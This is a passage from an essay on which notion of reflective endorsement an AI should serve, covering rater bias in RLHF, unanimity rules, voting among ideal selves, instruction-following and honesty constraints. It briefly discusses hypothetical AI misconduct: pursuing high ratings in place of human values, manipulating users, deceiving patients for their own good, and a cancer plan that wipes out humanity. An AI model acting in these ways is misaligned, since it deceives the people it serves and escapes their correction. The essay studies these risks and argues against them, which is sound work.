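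More data can't help if the notions never disagree on it, because the formula gives zero when *d* = 0. The other participant in Wentworth's dialogue wondered whether a trillion examples of happy people might define happiness well enough. They wouldn't mind if the AI preferred people to be emulations (minds running on computers), but would be horrified if it created unconscious copies of people that only acted as if they were having fun. Everybody who has fun in the examples is conscious, so the examples can't show whether consciousness matters.

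### Labels that favour the shallower notion

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the labels come from the intended notion and that the errors are random. Real raters give their present judgments, which are noisy and tend to err in particular directions.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined how stable such ratings are. In one dataset, people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. Using 16.7% as a rough value for *e* raises the number of examples from 85 to about 140.

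The less consistent raters rated content about 13 points less harmful on average than the others did, so their errors did not cancel out. Removing these raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Errors about reflective endorsement would probably favour the shallower notion. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to interactions with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Some users who sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, with comments like "it wasn't me". A developer who collected only the ratings would not find out about this regret.

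Suppose the intended notion is deep, but raters give the shallow verdict on 80% of the cases where the two disagree. An analyst who still assumes 10% random errors would calculate average evidence of 0.02 × (0.2 − 0.8) × 2.197 ≈ −0.026 per example. After about 114 examples, the analyst would favour the wrong notion by 20 to 1, and would grow more confident in it with further examples.

Modelling the bias would help only if the developers knew what it was. In an example from *bias in rationality is much worse than noise*, a person's valuations average $31.25 instead of the expected $25. The person may have simple preferences and a bias called anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts estimates towards it, or may have no such bias and a strange preference that produces the same valuations. Both explanations fit equally well however many valuations one collects. Similarly, a rater who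 tells Dana to decline the job may be applying the shallow notion correctly or making a predictable mistake about the deep one.

Removing inconsistent raters would not be enough either. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check, even if the developers meant "emotionally supportive". A rater who always takes "on reflection" to mean "after a week" would also pass.

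Asking people again after a month or a year would provide better labels for moderately deep notions, but these labels would still contain errors because memory is selective. Wentworth recalls theme park visits where he spent 95% of the time in queues, yet queues make up only about 30% of his memory of the day. For the deepest notions, there may be no competent raters.

### Wentworth's window

Ratings are only a proxy for what people want, but Wentworth suggested that noisy ratings might lead a model to rely on human values themselves. If the model already contains a simple embedding of those values, it could use that embedding to predict the ratings fairly well. Modelling the raters would work better, but if the data were noisy enough, the model might never learn this and would keep using human values instead.

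The data would have to be good enough to suggest human values but too noisy for the model to learn the details of the rating process. Wentworth warned that this window "may not even exist."

The evidence formula gives a rough estimate of the window's size. Suppose the labels follow the rating process with 10% random errors, and values and the rating process disagree on 2% of cases. Suppose also that values start with odds of 1,000 to 1 over the rating process because the model can represent them more simply. Those odds would be even after about 200 examples. If a cruder concept, such as politeness, disagreed with values on 20% of cases, about nine examples would be enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 against it. In this invented case, values would be well ahead of politeness and still ahead of the rating process from roughly 9 examples to 200.

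Purely random noise wouldn't widen the window, because it slows all the comparisons equally. If 40% of the labels were wrong, each comparison would take about 22 times as many examples. Noise would help only if it were concentrated on the cases where the ratings misrepresent people's values, and developers who could identify those cases could correct the ratings instead.

A window that separates values from politeness is unlikely to separate one reflective notion from another. If a shallow and a deep notion disagree on one case in a thousand, distinguishing them takes 1,700 examples, and only 200 are available. If they disagreed on 2% of cases, 85 examples might be enough, but the labels for those cases would mostly follow the shallow notion. Developers might therefore get something like human values, but probably the version closest to what raters think today.

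Wentworth became less hopeful about training on ratings. In the 2023 dialogue, he expects such training to aim an AI at its own concept of the rating process, because pursuing high ratings earns more reward than pursuing human happiness whenever the two differ during training.

### When one notion becomes several

All these calculations assume that the notions stay fixed, but a concept can split as an AI learns more. Byrnes warns of this in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, where he accepts that an AI devoted to "human flourishing" might prevent people from changing themselves in superficial ways, because the result would match "human" less well. Today almost everything that counts as a flourishing person is also clearly human, so nobody has to decide which part of the concept matters more.

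The notion of reflective endorsement could also split in two. At present, people can gain the settled judgment that comes from decades of reflection only by spending decades reflecting. Suppose an AI discovered a drug that produced the same calm and confidence in an afternoon. "What Dana would want after decades of reflection" could then mean what she would want after actually reflecting for that long, or what she would want in the state of mind that such reflection usually produces. A model that had treated these as one notion would now have two, which would give different answers about whether to trust Dana after she took the drug. Developers couldn't have separated them earlier by collecting more examples, because both notions had always given the same answer.

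Whether any reasonable way of extending a vague human concept will do may depend on whether the concept is a single cluster with blurred edges or several separate clusters that share a name. Wentworth draws this distinction, though he thinks things might turn out all right if developers really managed to align an AI with the ordinary concept of happiness. To illustrate separate clusters, he imagines Alice asking for a "flurgle", which might mean a chair, a petunia, a volcano or a whale. If Bob hands her a petunia, he has given her one of the things she might have meant, but it may not be what she wanted. Wentworth's partner in the dialogue suspects that happiness is in between, a loose group of related clusters. If the same is true of reflective endorsement, an AI that followed one of the clusters after they split would probably do better than one that picked among unrelated meanings, but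 the developers would not have chosen which cluster it followed.

### Acting only where the notions agree

Instead of selecting one notion, developers could keep several and let the AI act only where they agree. Carroll and colleagues propose a formal rule of this kind. Let *θ* stand for any set of preferences the person could come to have, *π* for a way of acting, and *EU*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*π*) for how good its results are expected to be by the standards of *θ*. The AI may follow *π* only if:

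*EU*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*π*) ≥ *EU*<sub>*θ*</sub>(doing nothing), for every *θ*

The rule is to choose, among the ways of acting that pass, one that can't be improved by some standards without becoming worse by others. The paper compares this rule with seven other objectives, including coherent extrapolated volition, and finds that all seven can leave a person worse off, by some of that person's possible standards, than if the AI didn't exist.

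The rule would probably still let an AI help Dana, because most of the notions would approve of telling her about the fault in the building and the dull work. But it would be very restrictive about larger matters. In Bob's case it permits only inaction, which seems right. Carroll and colleagues note that the rule still permits only inaction when the story is changed to make the influence seem desirable but the mathematics stays the same. They suggest that if nothing an AI can do is clearly good by every standard, people should ask whether to build it at all.

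Inaction isn't always neutral. If Dana has an offer that expires on Friday and the AI that was supposed to reply for her does nothing, it has in effect declined the offer.

The rule also becomes more restrictive as developers add notions. If seven rivals each disagree with the intended notion on a different 2% of cases, at least two notions will disagree in 14% of cases. A single notion can also block nearly everything. If one community would conclude, after long reflection, that people shouldn't rely on machines at all, the rule would block even the transposed hymn. The developers could leave that notion out, but they would then be deciding whose reflection counts, which the rule was meant to avoid. Carroll and colleagues include only preferences that people could reach, and they acknowledge that covering unreachable ideals would require more value judgments. Railton's A+ and most deep notions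 are unreachable ideals.

Asking the user would avoid some of the paralysis. Another commenter on *Alignment By Default* suggested that an AI could do this whenever its hypotheses strongly conflict, to guard against hypotheses that predict well but would lead it to do something disastrous. The commenter warned that this is less reliable for learning values, because the AI might manipulate the user or interfere with the answers.

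Even an honest AI would get its answers from Dana as she is now. It could tell her the relevant facts before asking, but it couldn't give her the years of reflection. The policy "act where the notions agree and otherwise ask" therefore amounts to following a shallow, well-informed notion wherever Dana gives a clear answer. That may be a good policy for decisions about her job, since it is her life and she can change her mind. It is harder to apply to decisions that affect people who can't be asked, such as future generations.

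One compromise is to require agreement among the notions only for irreversible or radical actions, and to let the AI follow the person's informed wishes in everything else. This would keep the AI useful and apply the strictest rule where choosing the wrong notion would do the most damage. It would require some way to notice when small steps add up to a large one. Sharma and colleagues warn that conversations which seem harmless individually can compound until people find themselves in circumstances that no longer reflect their values. Dana could end up with a life that most of the notions would have ruled out at the start, even if no single piece of advice was irreversible.

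## Whether any rule for choosing a notion is principled

A policy that restricts only irreversible actions still has an AI follow the person's informed wishes in everyday matters, so it favours that notion for most of what the AI does. Someone who wanted deeper reflection, or wanted a community to have the final say, could fairly ask what justifies that choice.

A principled rule has to pass two tests. It has to pick one notion, or at least a group of notions that lead to the same actions. There also has to be a reason to give that pick authority, beyond the fact that the rule picked it. Choosing the notion that comes first in the alphabet passes the first test but fails the second. "Follow the wisest notion" fails the first test because it doesn't identify which notion is wisest, though most people would defer to wisdom.

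### The reason for idealizing

If we knew why we care what Dana would want with better information, we might also know how much information she needs. David Enoch asked why such improved desires should matter in *Why Idealize?*, a 2005 article about theories on which a person's attitudes make things good for her. One of his examples is a watch, which people improve to make it more accurate. But if Dana's desires are what make playing good for her, it is unclear what improved desires would be more accurate about.

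As Sobel recounts, Enoch grants for the sake of argument that idealized desires give more plausible verdicts, but thinks this isn't enough to justify idealization, because people could construct many theories that fit the same verdicts. But he concedes that philosophers who openly set out to revise ordinary ideas about value, as many defenders of idealization do, are in a better position to justify it.

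Sobel's own answer is that information gives people an accurate picture of what they are choosing. In a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best, she would clean her palate between flavours, be equally hungry for each one and taste them in varied order. These precautions only make sure she knows what each flavour is like, without assuming that a particular one is the right answer. Suppose Dana wanted the job because she expected it to absorb her. The job is repetitive, so she wanted the job as she falsely imagined it, and in that sense she didn't really want this job.

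This is a good reason to idealize, and it gives some guidance about how far to go. It supports telling Dana everything that affects what each option would be like, but not teaching her chemistry. Sobel accepts that the reason loses its force where no procedure could provide an accurate picture, a worry he had raised earlier about comparing whole lives.

Sobel's reason is less helpful for choosing how deep the reflection should go. Years of reflection would take away Dana's belief that God requires her to play. If that belief is false, it gives her a false picture of playing and Sobel's reason supports correcting it, but if it is true, losing it makes her picture worse. Developers couldn't apply the reason here without taking a position on whether her belief about God is true.

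It is also unclear whether information should change a person's basic wants, the things they want for their own sake. Donald Hubin leaves these wants as they are and uses information only to find better ways of satisfying them. Sobel would let information change the basic wants too, though he admits that Hubin's approach makes actual desires a much more attractive basis for a theory. He also mentions another reason for idealizing, that people are more rational when they have more true beliefs, but this gives no obvious place to stop short of knowing everything. Sobel sets it aside because other defenders of idealization asked for less. Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that they have accurate powers of imagination.

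Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dorsey argues that critics and defenders have both overlooked the very different roles idealization can play in a theory of this kind. Dorsey holds that the central idea of subjectivism requires idealizing people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists do. If idealization has several roles, each may call for a different amount of it, so even a complete answer to Enoch might support more than one notion. The debate also does not address the choice of standpoint, because it assumes that a person's own desires determine what is good for her.

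### The simplest notion, or the most predictive

Developers could avoid the philosophical question by choosing the notion with the shortest description, or the one that best predicts what people do. If one notion is a natural abstraction, both rules might lead to it. The best argument for these rules is that developers could apply them without relying on their own moral opinions, and that two teams working on the same model should get the same result.

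But they would get the same result only if they used the same measure. In one model the shortest description might start from present wishes and add reflection, while in another it might start from a wise old age and remove experience. The most predictive notion, like a natural latent, can change with what the model has to predict.

Even when such a rule picks one notion, it is doubtful that the notion has any authority. Scientists have a reason to prefer simple theories if the truth is often simple. Carlsmith considers extending this preference to values, but asks why anyone should do so if there is no independent truth about values. Choosing the most predictive notion has a related problem, because people's mistakes are part of what a model predicts. If Dana usually agrees with whoever spoke to her last, the most predictive account of her will include that habit.

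Predictiveness matters for interpreting requests. If Dana asks an AI what she would want on reflection, the most common meaning of her words is a sensible first guess at what she meant. But this gives developers no reason to use the same notion for decisions she never asked about, such as how to educate children who aren't born yet.

### Letting the actual person choose

Horne would leave the choice to the person. If Greenie, the environmentalist with many ideal selves, knew about them all, she would choose to become one of them, and Horne thinks she should do what that self wants her to do. Horne compares the chosen self to a trustee, who looks after someone's interests without taking orders from them.

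The proposal plausibly passes the second test. Greenie gives the chosen self its authority, so she is less likely to find its advice alien, and every candidate is already consistent and well informed. One might object that the actual Greenie is confused and badly informed, which is why idealization was necessary. Horne replies that idealization has already removed the options that rest on mistakes, and the choice among the rest is up to her. That seems right when she is choosing between marine biology and climate science, but it is less reassuring when the candidates include the eco-terrorist, and Horne allows that Greenie might see that life and feel she had been looking for it all along.

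Her choice would also need updating. If Greenie chooses the conservationist and soon afterwards starts living like the banker, she can't defend this by pointing out that the banker was one of her original candidates. Horne argues that her ideal selves have changed, because they now develop from someone committed to conservation. She has made no mistake if one of the new selves would still go into banking after considering the commitment and what she would lose by breaking it. An AI acting for her would therefore have to work out the candidates again whenever she made a serious commitment.

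On the first test, Horne acknowledges that the proposal works only if Greenie's choice would be determinate. Horne assumes it would be, but concedes that nobody could really be aware of all their ideal selves. An AI would have to predict what Greenie would choose in this impossible situation, and the prediction could depend on how long she looked at the candidates, how much she learned about each and which one she met first. Those are settings for depth and information, so the proposal still requires a choice between notions. It also leaves standpoint open, because Greenie can choose among her own ideal selves but has no special right to choose for humanity.

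### Notions that approve themselves

Developers could instead use each notion to work out which notion the person would want to govern, and keep whichever one selects itself. The last two clauses of Yudkowsky's definition work roughly like this. The rule does eliminate some notions. Dana, exhausted after a late concert, might want nobody to act on what she wants at that moment, and ask them to wait until morning. A notion based on her wishes at midnight would then fail the test, because she wouldn't want those wishes to govern.

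Unfortunately, several notions can pass. Let *W* be what Dana would want after a week of thought, and *Y* what she would want after many years. Suppose the Dana of each notion scores, from 0 to 10, how good it would be for an AI to follow each one:

| Who is judging | AI follows *W* | AI follows *Y* |
|---|---|---|
| Dana after a week | 10 | 4 |
| Dana after many years | 3 | 9 |

After a week of reflection she still believes in her calling and expects that an AI following *Y* would lead her away from it. After many years she thinks the calling was a mistake and doesn't want an AI to protect it. Each notion supports its own use, so the choice between them depends on which one the developers consult.

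Each column adds up to 13. Slightly different scores would break the tie, but the totals mean something only if both Danas use the scale the same way. If one point from the older Dana is worth two from the younger, the totals become 16 for *W* and 22 for *Y*, and we can't tell from the scores which weighting is right.

The rule can also select nothing. The younger Dana might trust her older self's judgment, while the older Dana wishes she still had the conviction of her youth. Even when exactly one notion approves itself, that is weak evidence of its authority because, as Carlsmith pointed out, people can be grateful for having been brainwashed.

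### Small steps, each approved by the last

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed in a comment under Carlsmith's essay that people shouldn't accept an idealized version of themselves just because that version approves of itself. He suggested idealizing in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next. An AI would start with the actual Dana and work out which modest improvement she would trust, perhaps a month without money worries. The improved Dana would choose the next improvement, and so on. Christiano also pointed to larger problems: people currently have to think about what is good while fending off catastrophes and competing with each other, and they might reasonably trust versions of themselves who didn't have to.

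This clearly improves on plain self-approval, because a brainwashed Dana would get authority only if an earlier, saner Dana had approved the step that produced her. Carlsmith replied that this seemed a reasonable kind of idealized self to defer to, including on how to continue.

Small steps can still add up to a change that the person would have refused. Suppose Dana's devotion stands at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and at each step she would accept a change of up to 5 points if it came with clearer thinking. Twelve steps could take her down to 20, and four could take her up to 100. She would have approved every step on both paths, but the two results would probably lead to different verdicts about her job. Developers could also require the original Dana to approve the final result. That would prevent the drift, but it would also rule out changes she can't yet appreciate, so the rule would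 amount to a fairly shallow notion.

Christiano expects the simple version of the method to lose its value quickly, once people have fixed the most obvious and urgent problems and only the hard questions about idealization remain. He also thinks even the early steps involve value judgments, because a person's desires conflict and different improvements would strengthen different desires. This is easier to see in groups, where an early step can change who holds power.

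Another reader of the essay suggested trusting an improved self only while it stays within the bounds set by human evolution, since our instincts about whom to trust may fail outside them. This rule would exclude galaxy Joe, but it would not help Dana, because both of her possible futures are well within the human range.

### Putting the notions to a vote

If no notion has a better claim than the others, giving each one a vote seems fair. Horne considers this for ideal selves and has a hunch that it would favour moderate options. For example, Greenie's ideal selves who are scientists and conservationists would probably outvote the one who is an eco-terrorist.

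A vote among just three notions can fail to produce a winner, though. Suppose the company also offers Dana a part-time post, which consists of the dullest parts of the job but leaves her Sundays free. Let *x* be continuing to play, *y* the full-time job and *z* the part-time post. Three of the notions with Dana's own standpoint could rank them as follows:

| Notion | Ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
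| Deep, full information | *x*, *y*, *z* | Playing is the most absorbing option, and the part-time post is the dullest |
| Shallow, full information | *y*, *z*, *x* | The services will end, so what matters most is money for her parents |
| Shallow, ordinary information | *z*, *x*, *y* | She can follow her calling on Sundays and still earn something |

Two of the three notions rank *x* above *y*, two rank *y* above *z*, and two rank *z* above *x*. So whichever option the AI chose, two of the notions would rank the same alternative above it.

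Voting in stages would produce a winner, but whoever set the order would decide which one. If *x* faces *y* first, *x* wins but then loses to *z*. If *y* faces *z* first, the final winner is *x*, and if *x* faces *z* first, it is *y*. Horne also discusses the Borda count, which here would give two points for a first place and one for a second, so all three options would tie with three points.

Horne's hunch about moderation is most reliable when the options lie along a single spectrum and every voter prefers options closer to their favourite. A standard theorem then guarantees that the middle voter's favourite can't lose to any other option. With three options on such a spectrum, nobody would rank the middle one last. In Dana's case each option is ranked last by somebody, so no such spectrum exists.

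Adding more notions would usually break the tie, but the result would then depend on which notions are counted. Suppose the developers count a week of thought and eight days of thought as separate notions, both with full information. Both rank the options *y*, *z*, *x*, so the full-time job wins the Borda count with five points, against four for the part-time post and three for playing.

Horne is fairly confident that some voting method could overcome the technical problems and objects mainly on grounds of authority. Most people could never work out how their ideal selves would vote. Even someone who learned the result might not be moved by it, because the selves who supported it could have had contradictory reasons. An AI could solve the first problem by doing the calculations. But Dana could still reasonably ask why she should take a post that won the vote if no single line of thought led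 to it.

The argument from fairness is also stronger for people than for notions. Members of Dana's congregation have interests of their own, so there is some case for giving them a say in decisions that affect them. What Dana would want after a week of thought and after many years of thought are just two descriptions of what Dana wants, so denying either one a vote would not be unfair to it.

### Fixing the conditions in writing

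Developers could also choose the conditions openly instead of looking for a rule that discovers the right ones. They might write that the AI should follow what a person would choose for herself after a week of calm thought, with accurate information about every option.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, attempted a far more exact definition. Indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, means specifying an AI's goal through a process for working out what is valuable, without listing the values themselves. Christiano's definition relied on a particular person in a hypothetical situation, with a computer to help them, and was meant to be precise enough that code could calculate the value of an outcome, given an enormous amount of time. He didn't consider this an adequate solution to controlling AI, but thought it was the first precise goal to meet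 a "not terrible" standard, meaning that an AI could pursue it without obviously causing a disaster. He later worried that an AI might be able to acquire power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition.

A written definition does well on the first test, since the people who write it set the depth, information and standpoint directly. It is still somewhat ambiguous, because a model has to interpret the words using concepts it has learned. If the model imagines Dana's week of calm thought as a week of conversations with her pastor, the result will again reflect his influence. Precise code would avoid this ambiguity, but developers would then have to worry, as Christiano did, about whether the AI could use it.

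The text of a definition can't show that a week of reflection is better than a month. The definition's authority would have to come from how people adopted it, as a law's authority partly does. If the people the AI affects could read the definition, object to it and change it, they would have some reason to accept a week even though no argument proves a week is correct. They would have no such reason to accept a notion that developers used because it was the easiest to find in the model's activations.

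This makes an open definition more defensible than a hidden default, but it doesn't remove the choice. Somebody still has to decide the same three factors for a real group of people: who takes part in adopting the definition, what they need to know first and how long they have to discuss it.

### Following instructions instead

Seth Herd would postpone the choice. After describing how developers might select an AI's goals from its learned knowledge, he came to think that AI that follows instructions is easier to build and more likely than AI that pursues human values. He argues that the people in charge of AI projects like being in charge, and that keeping a person in the loop means a badly specified goal needn't become permanent.

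In Herd's example, someone asks an AI to cure cancer. The AI reports that it will use a gene drive, a method of spreading a genetic change through a population, to eliminate humanity painlessly. The user explains that people were supposed to survive, and the AI looks for another plan. Herd calls this "do what I mean and check". The AI can work with a much rougher model of the user's preferences because it discusses important actions with the user before carrying them out. A single user can stop a plan by objecting to it, which humanity as a whole probably couldn't do in time. Herd thinks it is far easier to model what one person wants now than what all of humanity would want in the long run, though he concedes that relying on one person's current wants is a worse way to get a future that everyone likes.

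The check works because the AI mentions the part of the plan that the user would object to. A real plan may have thousands of consequences, so the AI has to decide which ones to report. A sensible standard is to report whatever would change the user's mind if she knew about it, but that standard is itself a notion of reflective endorsement, with shallow reflection and full information. The AI faces a similar choice when it interprets an instruction. If Dana tells it to answer the company for her, it could decline for her at once, as she now wants, or tell her about the church building first.

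Another participant in the same discussion replied that an AI aligned with people's values would also keep them in the loop, to the extent that they wanted this. The participant worried that either kind of AI might pursue an imperfect model of its user's goals too forcefully, and liked the idea of limiting this by favouring ordinary outcomes. For example, when someone asks for a full cup, the rest of the world normally stays much the same, so an AI with this safeguard wouldn't gather the sun's energy to make certain that the cup was full. The safeguard needs no notion of reflection, but it is little help when people want something that has never happened before.

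The participant saw instruction-following, combined with accelerated and simulated reflection, as the most promising route to an AI that eventually pursues human values. Somebody would still have to choose a notion, because the AI would need instructions on how to simulate the reflection. Making that choice later has advantages, since people may have better tools and more evidence by then. Until then, the AI would serve the standpoint of whoever was authorised to instruct it.

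### A floor under every notion

Kazeev and Phan want certain standards to hold no matter who gives the instructions. They treat competence, which means solving the user's problem, as the objective, and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints. The AI should choose the most competent action among those that satisfy all three constraints. It can't trade a little honesty for a much better result, so no extrapolated wish could justify an exception. If none of the permitted actions is useful, the AI declines the request.

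The constraints matter most when a lie would help. Exaggerated confidence in a treatment can make a patient stick to it, so an AI that cared only about outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good. Kazeev and Phan would let the AI decide what to emphasise and when to raise a subject, as an honest doctor does, but not make anything up. Under their proposal, an AI couldn't lie to Dana about the job even if she would eventually be glad that it had. This is a valuable protection whichever notion the AI follows, because nobody can check predictions about what Dana will think after many years, and an AI could use them to excuse almost anything.

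Kazeev and Phan want evaluators to test the constraints against something other than people's approval. They suggest using forecasting scores to test accuracy, and comparing the AI's stated confidence with its internal probabilities to test honesty. Such tests can show whether an AI is honest, but not why honesty should override a person's wishes. To justify that, Kazeev and Phan rely on their claim about what people aspire to on reflection, so the constraints themselves depend on a notion of reflective endorsement.

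Most notions would lead to honesty in general, but they might differ on how strict it should be. Kazeev and Phan would let an AI draft a persuasive sales pitch but not fabricate a customer's testimonial. They admit this is a compromise, made because users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a pitch. Someone who had spent years thinking about advertising might draw the line elsewhere. The constraints can also conflict. Kazeev and Phan would accept an omission required by law as long as the AI or its developer disclosed the requirement where possible. If a law requires the AI to assert something false, the developer has to obey or leave the market.

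The floor also leaves most of Dana's decision open. An AI could give her accurate information about the building, her parents' needs and the repetitive work, break no laws, and still steer her towards either choice by what it emphasised. Kazeev and Phan would judge its competence by how well it served the user's goal, and they treat the choice between contested goals as a legitimate trade-off between values. But the eight notions disagree about what Dana's goal would be on reflection.
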